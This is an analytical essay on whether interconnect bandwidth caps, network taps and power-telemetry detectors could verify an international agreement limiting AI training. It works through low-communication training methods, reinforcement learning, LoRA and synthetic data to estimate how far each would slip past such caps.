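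It is less clear how far compression can go late in a training run. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated training over long optical fibres, without error feedback. A toy network of 22,000 weights, trained until it stopped improving, needed about 5 bits per entry. A language model of 70 million weights tolerated 1 bit, but only early in training, when crude updates can still point in a useful direction. Reddy concludes that the number of bits needed is between 1 and 5, and that it has yet to be measured for a language model late in training.

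### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run to use these methods over the open internet, which produced the model of the same name. Anyone with at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs could join, and a blockchain system paid participants whose updates improved the model. Up to 20 took part in each round, and at least 70 contributed over the whole run. They trained the model on 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

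In each round, the participants trained alone for 20 minutes, or 30 inner steps. They then uploaded their SparseLoCo updates to cloud storage and downloaded everyone else's, which took 70 seconds on average. The GPUs therefore spent 94.5% of the time computing. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet run with a model of 10 billion weights, an exchange took 8.3 minutes and the GPUs spent about 82% of the time computing.

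Lidin and colleagues report more than 146-fold compression. Participants sent 64 entries from each block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position, or 64 × 14 = 896 bits per block. At 32 bits per entry, the full block would take 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. But the calculations for Llama assume 16 bits per entry, which makes the compression only 73-fold. Using 146 in those calculations would underestimate the traffic by half. The most efficient possible encoding of the positions would raise the ratio from 73 to about 109.

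The stated link speeds are also too slow for the reported exchange time. Lidin and colleagues assume that no participant exceeds 110 Mb/s for uploads and 500 Mb/s for downloads. A compressed update is about 2 GB, which takes 145 seconds to upload at 110 Mb/s, twice the time reported for the entire exchange. Downloading 19 other updates at 500 Mb/s would take another ten minutes. The numbers roughly fit if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which would make the links eight times as fast. The run is therefore weak evidence that ordinary home connections are enough.

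A participant could have used a slower link by transferring data throughout the round. Spread over 20 minutes, the upload needs only 13 Mb/s, but the download needs about 250 Mb/s because it contains everyone else's updates. With a cap of 1 MB/s, the upload would take 33 minutes and the download more than ten hours. A central server could add up the updates and send back a single result. But each participant chooses different entries to send, so the sum has many more entries than any one update, and the server would have to compress it again.

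This imbalance matters for the suggestion that a pod might have a fast setting for incoming data only, so that its operator can load new models. Incoming data is the main bottleneck in a run like Covenant-72B. If incoming data were fast, only the cap on outgoing data would be left to stop the training, and the outgoing stream is about 19 times smaller than the incoming one.

Covenant-72B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as many tokens. It scored 67.1% to Llama 2's 65.6% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 80.6% to Llama 2's 84.3% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The models were trained on different data, so the scores do not isolate the effect of the training method, but they show that low-communication training can work for more than toy models.

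### Decoupled DiLoCo

Decoupled DiLoCo, Google DeepMind's latest version from April 2026, mainly addresses hardware failures. In earlier versions, all pods had to finish a round before any could continue, so one broken machine could delay thousands of chips. The new version removes this dependence by using a central program, the syncer, which holds the shared weights and collects updates from groups of chips called learners. The syncer can proceed with an update from a single learner, though it usually waits briefly for others. It counts updates more heavily when they come from learners that have processed more data. A failed learner can copy the current state from a healthy one and rejoin.

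Douillard, Rush and colleagues divide the model into 24 fragments and exchange one at every step, so each fragment crosses the link once every 24 steps. They simulated training a model with 5 billion weights across eight sites, with one-second steps, and estimated the bandwidth needed to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. Ordinary data parallelism needed 198 Gb/s. Decoupled DiLoCo with 4-bit updates needed 0.84 Gb/s, or 0.17 Gb/s with five-second steps.

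Douillard, Rush and colleagues also carried out a real training run of a model with 12 billion weights, using eight learners in four regions of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), the company's announcement, reports that the run used 2 to 5 Gb/s of bandwidth and was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same links. They call this comparison "somewhat contrived", since a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth in advance. It is more telling that the run was about as fast as one with all eight learners in the same data centre.

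These bandwidths are far above the limits proposed for AI verification. The 0.84 Gb/s in the simulation is 840 times the 1 Mb/s limit and 105 times the 1 MB/s limit, and the real run had at least 250 times the higher limit. The 1 GB/s cap in the BIS example, however, equals 8 Gb/s. That is more than Google used, so a product with that cap could take part in such a run at full speed.

Cloud operators have commercial reasons to keep improving these methods. Google wants to use spare chips wherever they are and to mix old and new hardware in one run. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) covers how to schedule DiLoCo's exchanges on infrastructure that also serves users. A government that wanted to train under a cap would find most of the necessary research already done.

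### How much bandwidth a run needs

The bandwidth that keeps a pod fully busy depends on five quantities:

bandwidth needed = (P × b) ÷ (C × H × t)

P is the number of weights, b the number of bits per entry before compression, C the compression factor, H the number of inner steps and t the length of a step in seconds. The formula gives 0.83 Gb/s for Google's simulation, which had 5 billion weights, 16 bits per entry, fourfold compression, 24 inner steps and one second per step. This is very close to the published figure.

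For Llama 3.1 405B, P × b ÷ t is 405 billion × 16 ÷ 6.2, or about 1,045 Gb/s. With 100-fold compression and 100 inner steps, this falls to 105 Mb/s, the basis for the original 1 Mb/s limit. With 150-fold compression and 500 inner steps instead, it falls to 14 Mb/s.

If the cap is lower than the bandwidth a run needs, the run slows down by the ratio of the needed bandwidth to the cap. Dividing the number of pods by this slowdown gives the number of uncapped pods that would do the same work in the same time. The table shows the results for 128 pods with 128 H100 GPUs each.

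| Compression and inner steps | Bandwidth needed | Slowdown at 1 Mb/s | Equivalent uncapped pods | Slowdown at 8 Mb/s (1 MB/s) | Equivalent uncapped pods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73-fold, 30 steps (as in Covenant-72B) | 476 Mb/s | 476 | 0.3 | 60 | 2.1 |
| 100-fold, 100 steps | 105 Mb/s | 105 | 1.2 | 13 | 9.8 |
| 150-fold, 500 steps | 14 Mb/s | 14 | 9.2 | 1.7 | 73 |

At 1 Mb/s, the first two combinations make the other 127 pods nearly useless, because one pod training alone would do about as well or better. At 1 MB/s, the third combination leaves the owner with more than half of the original capacity. The second cap is eight times the first, because a byte is eight bits, and that difference determines whether the measure works against a developer with the best methods.

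The table assumes that the pods compute and send at the same time, and that the data they receive is as compact as the data they send. If the pods have to stop computing during each exchange, the smallest slowdown rises from 1.7 to 2.7, and the number of equivalent pods falls from 73 to 47. The table also leaves out any loss of quality.

It may seem that a developer could escape the cap by training a smaller model, since P would be lower. With an ordinary dense model, this does not work. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a pod that performs F operations per second and processes T tokens per step needs t = 6 × P × T ÷ F seconds. When this goes into the formula, P cancels out:

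bandwidth needed = (b × F) ÷ (6 × C × H × T)

A smaller model has a smaller update, but the pod also finishes each step sooner. Mixture-of-experts models need more bandwidth for the same amount of computation, because their updates still cover every expert.

The second formula also shows that faster pods need faster links. A Covenant-72B participant needed only 13 Mb/s for uploads partly because its eight GPUs took 40 seconds per step. A pod with 128 of the same GPUs would take 2.5 seconds and need about 210 Mb/s. As chips improve, a fixed cap leaves a larger share of their capacity idle. The developer can compensate by raising T, the amount of text per step. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) reports that DiLoCo tolerates larger batches than ordinary training does.

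### The cost in quality

The formula multiplies the savings from compression and inner steps as if they were independent, so 150-fold compression and 500 inner steps give a 75,000-fold saving. In experiments, the two interfere with each other. The next table gives the final loss that Sarfi and colleagues measured for their 512-million-weight model with eight workers. Ordinary training reached a loss of 2.69.

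| Inner steps | 1.56% of entries sent | 3.12% sent | 25% sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.74 | 2.70 | 2.77 |
| 50 | 2.89 | 2.83 | 2.78 |
| 100 | 3.02 | 2.96 | 2.82 |

The best result comes from sending about 3% of the entries with 15 inner steps, but 25% with 100 steps. With 100 steps, the workers exchange data almost seven times less often but send eight times as many entries each time, so they don't reduce the total they send. After a long round, the useful changes are probably spread over many more weights, and a pod that sends only the largest changes leaves out too much.

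Covenant-72B also sent 1.56% of the entries, but with only 30 inner steps. At 100 steps, sending that share gave a loss of 3.02 with eight workers and 3.21 with 32. Both are worse than the 2.91 that the same researchers reached by training a model of 178 million weights in the ordinary way, using about an eighth of the computation. One worker training a smaller model alone could therefore have done better than all eight did together.

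These penalties can't be applied directly to a large run. The experiment lasted only 2,445 steps, so with 100 inner steps between exchanges, the workers exchanged updates just 24 times. A large run has hundreds of thousands of steps, so its workers could exchange updates many more times.

The increase in loss also seems to be smaller for larger models. Charles and colleagues trained models of different sizes with eight replicas and 30 inner steps. The loss was 3.9% higher than with ordinary training at 35 million weights, but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. With two replicas, the largest of these models did slightly better than with ordinary training.

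More replicas still make the results worse, which *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes as a general weakness of DiLoCo when total computation is fixed. More inner steps have the same effect. Google's latest version performed equally well with two to eight learners and slightly worse with 16. Covenant-72B had at most 20 participants per round. No published run of comparable size has used close to 128 replicas.

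Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, converts the results of Charles and colleagues into computation in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Going from one node to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computing power, so a run needs 1.5 times the computation. If the same factor applies to every further eightfold increase, 10,000 nodes would need six times the computation of a centralised run, and 128 pods about 2.6 times. That would reduce the 73 equivalent pods in the most favourable case to about 28, and the 9.2 at 1 Mb/s to between three and four. This adjustment is crude because the underlying experiments used 30 inner steps, not 500.

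### Whether a stricter limit answers the objection

A supporter of the cap can reply that training over the internet is not relevant, because a cap can be far below internet speeds. Epoch AI takes 60 Mb/s as a typical upload speed for a home connection, which is 60 times the 1 Mb/s limit. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that a distributed run of 10²⁵ FLOP over 100 Mb/s links would cost only about three times as much as a centralised one, but those links are 100 times as fast as the limit allows. If training methods improve, the verifier can lower the cap again.

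The first part of this reply is largely right for a limit of 1 Mb/s. With the compression that Covenant-72B used, an update for Llama 3.1 405B would be about 11 GB and take 25 hours to send. The pods could exchange updates about once a day, and at Llama's training speed each pod would take about 14,000 inner steps between exchanges. The original DiLoCo experiments tested at most 2,000 inner steps between exchanges.

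At 1 MB/s, however, the same update takes about three hours, long enough for 1,800 inner steps. Douillard and colleagues tried intervals in this range in 2023, although on a very small model and without this kind of compression. A 1 MB/s cap therefore leaves little margin against methods that researchers have already begun to test.

Even at 1 Mb/s, the experiments leave the size of the margin uncertain. Developers under a cap would keep training between daily exchanges rather than leave their chips idle, and accept that the copies drift apart. If the harm from this drift depends on the number of steps between exchanges, 14,000 steps is probably far too many. But it may depend more on the number of exchanges in the whole run. The 2023 experiment with 1,000 inner steps had only 64 exchanges, and perplexity was just 2.9% higher than with 50 inner steps. A three-month run with one exchange a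 day would have nearly 90. The results from SparseLoCo suggest that combining such long gaps with strong compression would be much more harmful, but those runs were short and the models small. An experiment with a few billion weights and several thousand inner steps would be more useful to the designers of a cap than further calculation.

Epoch AI is relaxed about internet training because it expects the supply of chips to be the real obstacle and bandwidth to be a manageable problem. By late 2025, the largest internet runs had used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest centralised ones. Their computation was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the frontier, and they would need more than five years to catch up even if both trends continued. This reasoning does not carry over to an international agreement, because a state with capped data centres already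 has the chips, in large buildings with reliable power and identical hardware, and bandwidth is the main obstacle left.

The second part of the reply, that the verifier can keep lowering the cap, is weaker. The cap cannot go below what inference needs, and that amount has been rising. The pod of 72 GPUs serving DeepSeek-R1 needed about 11 Mb/s at two bytes per token. With 150-fold compression and 500 inner steps, training the same model would need about 14 Mb/s per pod, only 1.2 times as much. If training worked well with those settings, any cap that allowed ordinary inference would barely restrict training.

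Compressing the tokens to one bit each would restore some of the gap, since training would then need about 20 times as much bandwidth as inference. An agreement that relies on lowering the cap would therefore need operators to adopt strong token compression before a better training method makes it urgent. The verifier would also have to learn of such a method in time. Google and Covenant AI published theirs, but a government preparing to break the agreement would have a strong reason to keep its method secret.

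## The objection that training increasingly consists of inference

Better compression makes gradients smaller, but some kinds of training need few gradients anyway. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Most of the computation goes into producing the attempts, which is ordinary inference. If that inference makes models more capable, a rule that stops training but permits inference may allow much of the work it is meant to prevent.

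The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, made this argument about export controls in 2025. US rules mostly exempted NVIDIA's H20, a chip that is fairly slow at training but about 20% faster than the H100 at inference. According to IFP, inference had become critical to building frontier models, because developers use it for reinforcement learning and to write training data for later models. IFP wanted the government to control inference chips as well. An interconnect limit separates training from inference, as those export rules did, but it restricts the network links between chips instead of the chips themselves.

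### Reinforcement learning step by step

Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. All later training is called post-training, and much of it is reinforcement learning. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) describe a post-training run in detail. Their company, Prime Intellect, started from a pretrained model with 106 billion weights released by the Chinese company Z.ai.

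At the start of a step, the current model makes 16 attempts at each of 256 problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. An attempt can be up to 65,536 tokens long. A program then scores the attempts, for example by comparing the final answer with the correct one or by running the model's code against tests. A success typically earns a reward of 1 and a failure 0.

The score of attempt i, written rᵢ, matters only in comparison with the other attempts at the same problem:

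Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₆) / 16

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets an advantage A of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. The training chips then run forward and backward passes over the attempts. The resulting update makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Finally, the training chips send the new weights to the generating chips, which use them for the next attempts.

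In practice, the generating chips keep running with slightly old weights while the training chips compute the next update. Senghaas and colleagues discarded attempts that had fallen more than eight updates behind. Each step took about 1,500 seconds.

Generation used 44 of the 60 servers in this run, and the updates used the other 16. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier run by the same company, in which generation took about 4.5 times as much computation as training. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites figures for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, in which generation took 12,202 seconds, or 87% of a step.

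Much of this work is wasted, because when all 16 attempts at a problem succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Jaghouar and colleagues expect the share of inference to rise further as developers move to harder tasks, where successes are rarer.

### What crosses a pod's boundary

Prime Intellect ran INTELLECT-3's reinforcement learning on one ordinary cluster with fast links throughout. In a data centre with capped pods, all the gradients could have stayed inside one pod, because the 16 training servers contained 128 GPUs, the size of the pod in Scher and Thiergart's example. The 352 GPUs used for generation would have filled nearly three more pods.

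A generating pod takes in problems and sends out attempts. If every attempt had reached the maximum length, a pod of 128 GPUs would have produced about 65,000 tokens per second, or roughly 1 Mb/s at two bytes per token. Real attempts are shorter, so this traffic fits under even the strict cap. It also resembles the traffic of a pod serving users, because both pods do the same work. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) mentions a system called ROSE that borrows GPUs from a user-facing service to generate attempts. A verifier who only counts bytes could not tell whether a pod was serving users or generating attempts for training.

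Sending the new weights involves much more data. INTELLECT-2, a run from May 2025, trained a model with 32 billion weights using volunteers' computers around the world to generate the attempts. Sending the 62 GB of weights to all of them took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 Mb/s. A cap of 1 Mb/s would have increased this to almost six days, making the run impractical.

Several groups have since found that nearly all of this transfer is unnecessary. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, compared the weights before and after each training step in models with up to 7 billion weights. About 99% had not changed in the 16-bit form that the generating chips use. That form stores only two or three significant digits, so a weight changes only when the update exceeds about 1/256 of its value. For a weight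 of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. A typical reinforcement learning step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so it would take about 26 steps in the same direction before the 16-bit value changed. The training chips keep a more precise copy in which these small changes add up.

If the training chips send only the weights that changed, an update for a 7-billion-weight model shrinks from 14 GB to 140 MB, and the generating chips still end up with exactly the right weights. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also reports that more than 99% of weights often stay the same. Jiang and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, found that 0.6% to 1.2% of weights changed per step in six models. This saving depends on the very small steps that reinforcement learning needs to remain stable, because larger steps change more weights.

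In *RL Post-Training on Macs*, Miahi reports on a July 2026 run that comes close to the proposed cap. The company Pluralis trained a model with 8.3 billion weights to answer biomedical questions by searching a collection of research papers. Fourteen Macs in four countries generated attempts at the questions, and a single NVIDIA B200 GPU trained the model. The median update was 82 MB, compared with 9 GB for the full model, and the Macs received one about every ten minutes, an average of 1.1 Mb/s. The share of new questions that the model answered correctly on a single try rose from 29% to 63%.

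Larger models have larger updates, but their steps tend to take longer. If 1% of INTELLECT-3's weights changed per step, each update would be about 2.1 GB, and sending one every 1,500 seconds would require 11 Mb/s. The same calculation for Kimi K2, with 20 GB per update and steps of nearly four hours, also gives 11 Mb/s. Both estimates assume that the updates are as sparse as in Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, which used a different optimiser from INTELLECT-3's.

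Under a cap of 1 MB/s (8 Mb/s), INTELLECT-3's generating pods would receive each update in 35 minutes, or about one and a half steps, which would hardly matter. Under a cap of 1 Mb/s, each update would take 4.7 hours, and the pods would be working with weights more than eleven steps old. The developer could instead send one update for every four steps. Miahi and Belilovsky found that fewer than 2% of weights change even over eight steps, so the combined update would be at most about twice as large. To keep the attempts within eight updates of the current model, the developer would have to slow the run by a factor of roughly three to six. This slowdown is substantial, but far smaller than the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart wanted for pretraining.

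The cap is more effective if the training stage needs several pods. These pods have to exchange updates, as in pretraining, and such updates compress less well. Miahi and Belilovsky made the updates about 17 times smaller by combining their method with DiLoCo. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, each exchange would still be about 94 GB, which would take nearly nine days to send at 1 Mb/s and 26 hours at 1 MB/s. Stronger compression exists for pretraining, but it is unproven for reinforcement learning.

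At 1 Mb/s, the training stage of ordinary reinforcement learning has to fit within one pod. The proportions in published runs suggest that one training pod can use the output of about three to nine generating pods. A limit would therefore hold each run to about four to ten pods, unless the developer found a way to train with less data.

### LoRA

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is such a way. It leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. For each large matrix of weights W, the model uses

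W′ = W + γ·B·A

where B and A are two thin matrices and γ is a fixed number. Suppose W has 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns, or 268 million entries. If the adapter has rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row, with 32,768 entries between them. An adapter of rank r has r times as many. Only B and A change during training, so only they have to travel between pods.

An adapter cannot express every change that full training could make, but *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a comparison by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matched full training in reinforcement learning, even at rank 1. Those tests used mathematics problems and models with about 8 billion weights. LoRA also matched full training on small and medium-sized sets of worked examples. It fell behind when the data exceeded what the adapter could store, as in pretraining.

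Thinking Machines explains the result by how little information reinforcement learning provides. In pretraining the model learns something from every token, but in reinforcement learning a whole attempt of thousands of tokens yields only about one bit, namely whether it succeeded. One of the experiments used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, which yields about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-weight Llama model has 3 million weights, more than enough to store that information. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million attempts. Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce that training, but did not test this.

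A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 405B would have about 39 million weights, or 78 MB at two bytes per weight. A 1 GB adapter would have a rank of about 13. The table shows how long different transfers would take for a model of this size.

| What a pod sends or receives | Size | Time at 1 Mb/s | Time at 1 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 810 GB | 75 days | 9 days |
| Compressed updates between training pods (Miahi and Belilovsky's method) | 94 GB | 9 days | 26 hours |
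| The 1% of weights that change in a reinforcement learning step | 8.1 GB | 18 hours | 2.3 hours |
| An adapter of rank 13 | 1 GB | 2.2 hours | 17 minutes |
| An adapter of rank 1 | 78 MB | 10 minutes | 78 seconds |

A generating pod has to load the full weights once, but after that it only needs new adapters. Training pods would also have little data to exchange, since an adapter's gradients are as small as the adapter itself. At rank 1, they could exchange these gradients within INTELLECT-3's 25-minute step even at 1 Mb/s. LoRA could therefore allow a run to use more than one training pod, which would remove the limit on its size.

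There are two reasons for caution. Nobody has published a test of rank-1 adapters on a model with hundreds of billions of weights. Also, in some of Thinking Machines' supervised experiments, large batches hurt LoRA more than they hurt full training. A developer who spreads training over many pods usually wants large batches, so the extra pods might add less than expected.

### Synthetic data

Inference can also contribute to training even if the chips running it receive no updates. A developer can have one model write text, such as worked solutions to problems, and later train another model on this synthetic data.

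Before its reinforcement learning, INTELLECT-3 went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The datasets for the first stage contained about 217 billion tokens, and their main sources were reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had generated. At two bytes per token, that is 434 GB. A pod limited to 1 Mb/s can send out 62,500 tokens per second, so one pod could export all the data in 40 days and ten pods could do it in four. A cap barely affects the generation of such training data, because the output consists of tokens, which the cap is designed to let through.

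The training that follows does involve full gradients, and a cap slows it if it spans several pods. Senghaas and colleagues used eight copies of the model on 64 GPUs each. But the computation was modest. INTELLECT-3, a mixture-of-experts model, uses 12 billion of its weights for each token, so one pass over 217 billion tokens takes about 6 × 12 billion × 217 billion, or 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. One pod of 128 H100s, running as efficiently as Meta's chips did for Llama, would finish in about four days.

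A limit of 1 Mb/s severely slows post-training that moves full gradients between pods, such as fine-tuning a very large model on hundreds of billions of tokens. It slows reinforcement learning on the full weights by a small factor and restricts its scale. It has little or no effect on synthetic data generation, on reinforcement learning with small adapters, or on any fine-tuning that fits in one pod. A limit of 1 MB/s would also leave most full-weight reinforcement learning unaffected, as long as the training stage fits in one pod.

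### How developers divide their computing power

How much this matters depends partly on how developers use their computing power. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), which draws on evidence from MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that recently went public, finds that the run that produces a released model accounts for less than half of the computing budget for research and development. The rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that OpenAI also spent most of its 2024 research computing on experiments.

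These estimates exclude the computing used to serve users, and they do not separate pretraining from reinforcement learning. No precise breakdown into pretraining, reinforcement learning, experiments and serving is public for any of the largest American developers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

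The available figures still weaken the case for a cap somewhat. Its main target is the large pretraining run, which accounts for only a minority of research spending, and it would not affect the many experiments small enough to run on one pod. But a small share of the budget can be indispensable, since all post-training starts from a pretrained model.

### Whether a block on new pretraining is enough

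Defenders of a cap can use that last point in their reply. A model learns nothing through reinforcement learning from a problem on which every attempt fails, so it must already be fairly capable. Reinforcement learning also gives the model little information. The 320,000 bits in Thinking Machines' experiment come to 40 KB, far too little to teach a model a new field of science. Reinforcement learning probably works largely by making a model use what it has already learned more reliably. If so, a government that blocks new pretraining also limits what post-training can achieve, even if nobody knows how high that limit is.

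INTELLECT-3 gives some idea of how much post-training can add below that ceiling. The table compares it with three other models. GLM-4.5-Air is Z.ai's own post-trained version of the same pretrained model. GLM-4.5 is about three times as large, and DeepSeek-R1, which generated much of INTELLECT-3's training data, is about six times as large. Senghaas and colleagues report all the scores, in percent.

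| Test | INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air | GLM-4.5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 88.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 | 73.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 69.3 | 61.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 74.4 | 73.3 | 77.0 | 77.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 81.9 | 73.9 | 83.5 | 75.3 |

Better post-training of the same base raised the mathematics score by 6 points and the programming score by 8, enough to overtake both larger models. The science score rose by only 1 point and stayed below theirs. These results fit the idea that post-training improves reasoning more than knowledge, but the 8-point gain on MMLU-Pro does not. The comparison understates the total effect of post-training because the baseline, Z.ai's own version, had already been post-trained.

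Other runs show how much the gains depend on the starting point. INTELLECT-2 began with QwQ-32B, which had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. Two weeks of experiments raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 76.6% to 78.8%, left its 2025 score almost unchanged and slightly worsened its ability to follow instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues think larger gains would require a better base model or better tasks. Pluralis more than doubled its model's score, but on one narrow skill that the model had barely used before. INTELLECT-3's scores were still rising when the run ended.

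A block on pretraining would therefore slow progress but not stop it. Strong pretrained models already exist, and anyone can download some of them, as Prime Intellect did. A government under a cap could spend years improving such a model at mathematics, programming and other tasks that a program can score. These include some of the skills that most worry supporters of an agreement. The government would have more trouble producing a model with much broader knowledge. It is unknown how far post-training can improve a fixed starting model, given a large country's computing power.

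People at MIRI have taken account of this in their draft of an international agreement. According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, the draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and sets a separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for post-training. Runs above 10²² FLOP need approval and oversight. INTELLECT-3's first round of fine-tuning would need approval but stay well below the post-training ceiling. A bandwidth cap cannot enforce that ceiling, because much of the computation would look like inference. The verifier would need another way to find out what the chips were working on.

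The designers of the cap acknowledge the gap. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that agreements might later have to cover post-training or inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list reinforcement learning and LoRA among the mechanism's weaknesses and say it "may not be effective given such methods". They tested neither method with their prototype, and they leave open whether reinforcement learning under a cap could make models significantly more capable. The Pluralis run suggests that a first test would be cheap, since its weight updates needed just over 1 Mb/s per computer and its training stage used a single GPU.

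## The case for inspecting traffic or tracking chips instead

A pod that stays under a 1 Mb/s cap may be serving users, generating attempts for reinforcement learning or training a small adapter, and a traffic counter gives much the same reading in each case. Some researchers would therefore rely mainly on other checks. Naci Cankaya proposes recording what crosses the links, so that an inspector can later work out what the chips were doing. Robi Rahman of MIRI prefers to track the chips themselves, and has also helped build a detector that recognises training from a chip's power use and similar readings. Chips that cannot train at all are a more distant option.

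### Network taps

A network tap copies the data on a link without interrupting the flow. On an optical fibre, a passive tap can be a splitter that diverts part of the light. An active tap receives the data and sends them on, which adds a short delay. Passive splitting doesn't work on copper cables, which link the chips inside many racks. A tap there would need extra electronics and the cooperation of the companies that make the switches or signal boosters.

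If the taps sent full copies to the verifier, they would expose users' conversations and possibly the model's weights. nacicankaya therefore proposes that they send only a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the data. Anyone who holds the data can recompute the hash, but nobody can recover the data from the hash, and changing a single bit of the data gives a different hash.

The prover first declares which models its chips run, with what software and on what inputs. While the chips run, the taps hash the traffic, timestamp the hashes and send them to the verifier, and the prover stores the original data. Later the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the prover must load the matching data into a separate, secure verification cluster. If the recomputed hashes match those from the taps, this is the same data that crossed the link. The cluster then reruns the declared workload. For a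 chatbot, Sarbakysh and Moskvin explain, it feeds the logged input tokens to the same model and checks that the model produces the logged output tokens.

The verifier can work with a small sample. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing a prover who falsified 0.1% of the records, however much traffic the data centre handles. If 1% of the records were false, 320 checks would give the same chance.

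Network taps could catch much of the post-training that a bandwidth cap allows. A 78 MB adapter can cross a 1 Mb/s link in ten minutes while staying within the cap, but a tap would record the transfer and the prover would have to account for it. If a pod generated attempts for reinforcement learning, the prover would have to declare which model it was running, and the verifier could ask why that model kept changing.

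The cost of taps depends on which links they cover. For the links between a data centre and the outside world, nacicankaya estimates less than 0.01% of the cost of the facility, assuming 200,000 GPUs and a hundred times more traffic than the facility's text answers would produce. About 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each would cost $885,000, compared with about $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. Inside the building, taps on the links to storage would cost about 0.3% to 0.5% of the facility, and taps on the links between computing units about 0.2% to 1.5%, though the latter links carry so much data that the taps could record only random samples.

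Taps at the edge of the building make it harder to get the results of a secret training run out unnoticed, but they don't prevent the run. Internal taps can detect the run, but only if its traffic crosses them. Google's largest pods hold more than 9,000 chips, so a frontier training run could finish inside one without its traffic crossing a tap between pods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers taps on individual chips very difficult to add, because the links at that level carry terabytes per second. Taps on servers or racks would handle rates nearer 100 GB/s and work with more standard equipment, but they give a less complete picture.

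Much of the hardware already exists. The German stock exchange uses dozens of similar devices to record trading traffic with precise times. An AI agreement also needs devices that work between parties who distrust each other, and Cankaya and colleagues have designed one for the edge of a data centre. The verifier supplies the processor that calculates the hashes, and an optical splitter gives the prover a copy of everything that processor sends out. The prover can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else has leaked, so the two sides don't need to agree on a chip they both trust. Nobody has built the device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers would need a few months to demonstrate it.

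Rerunning the workloads is the harder part. Chips round their results slightly differently depending on the order in which they add numbers, so an honest rerun may not give identical output. Inference can be exactly repeatable if the hardware and software are the same and requests are grouped the same way, so Cankaya and colleagues suggest making the prover log these details. Until reruns match exactly, a verifier must tolerate small differences, which leave some room for hidden messages. They consider this the main unsolved weakness of their design.

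Both sides also have to trust the verification cluster with the prover's weights and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of twenty ways to govern AI at the inference stage, likewise identifies verification as the main bottleneck in every scenario it considers.

### Recognising training from power and other readings

A detector is a less intrusive way to find out what a chip is doing. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy per token as inference. Training also has a distinctive rhythm because it repeats a cycle of forward pass, backward pass and weight update.

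*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a detector that distinguished training from inference and other work with 98.2% accuracy. It used nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs already provide, including power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and traffic between the GPU and the rest of its server, but not the contents of any computation. Rahman and Tajdari took these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as scientific computing and video rendering.

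The detector wrongly flagged about 3% of the samples that contained no training. In a building with 10,000 GPUs that only served users, that rate would produce around 300 false alarms at any moment. To reduce them, a verifier would have to combine readings over a longer time or accept a higher risk of missing real training.

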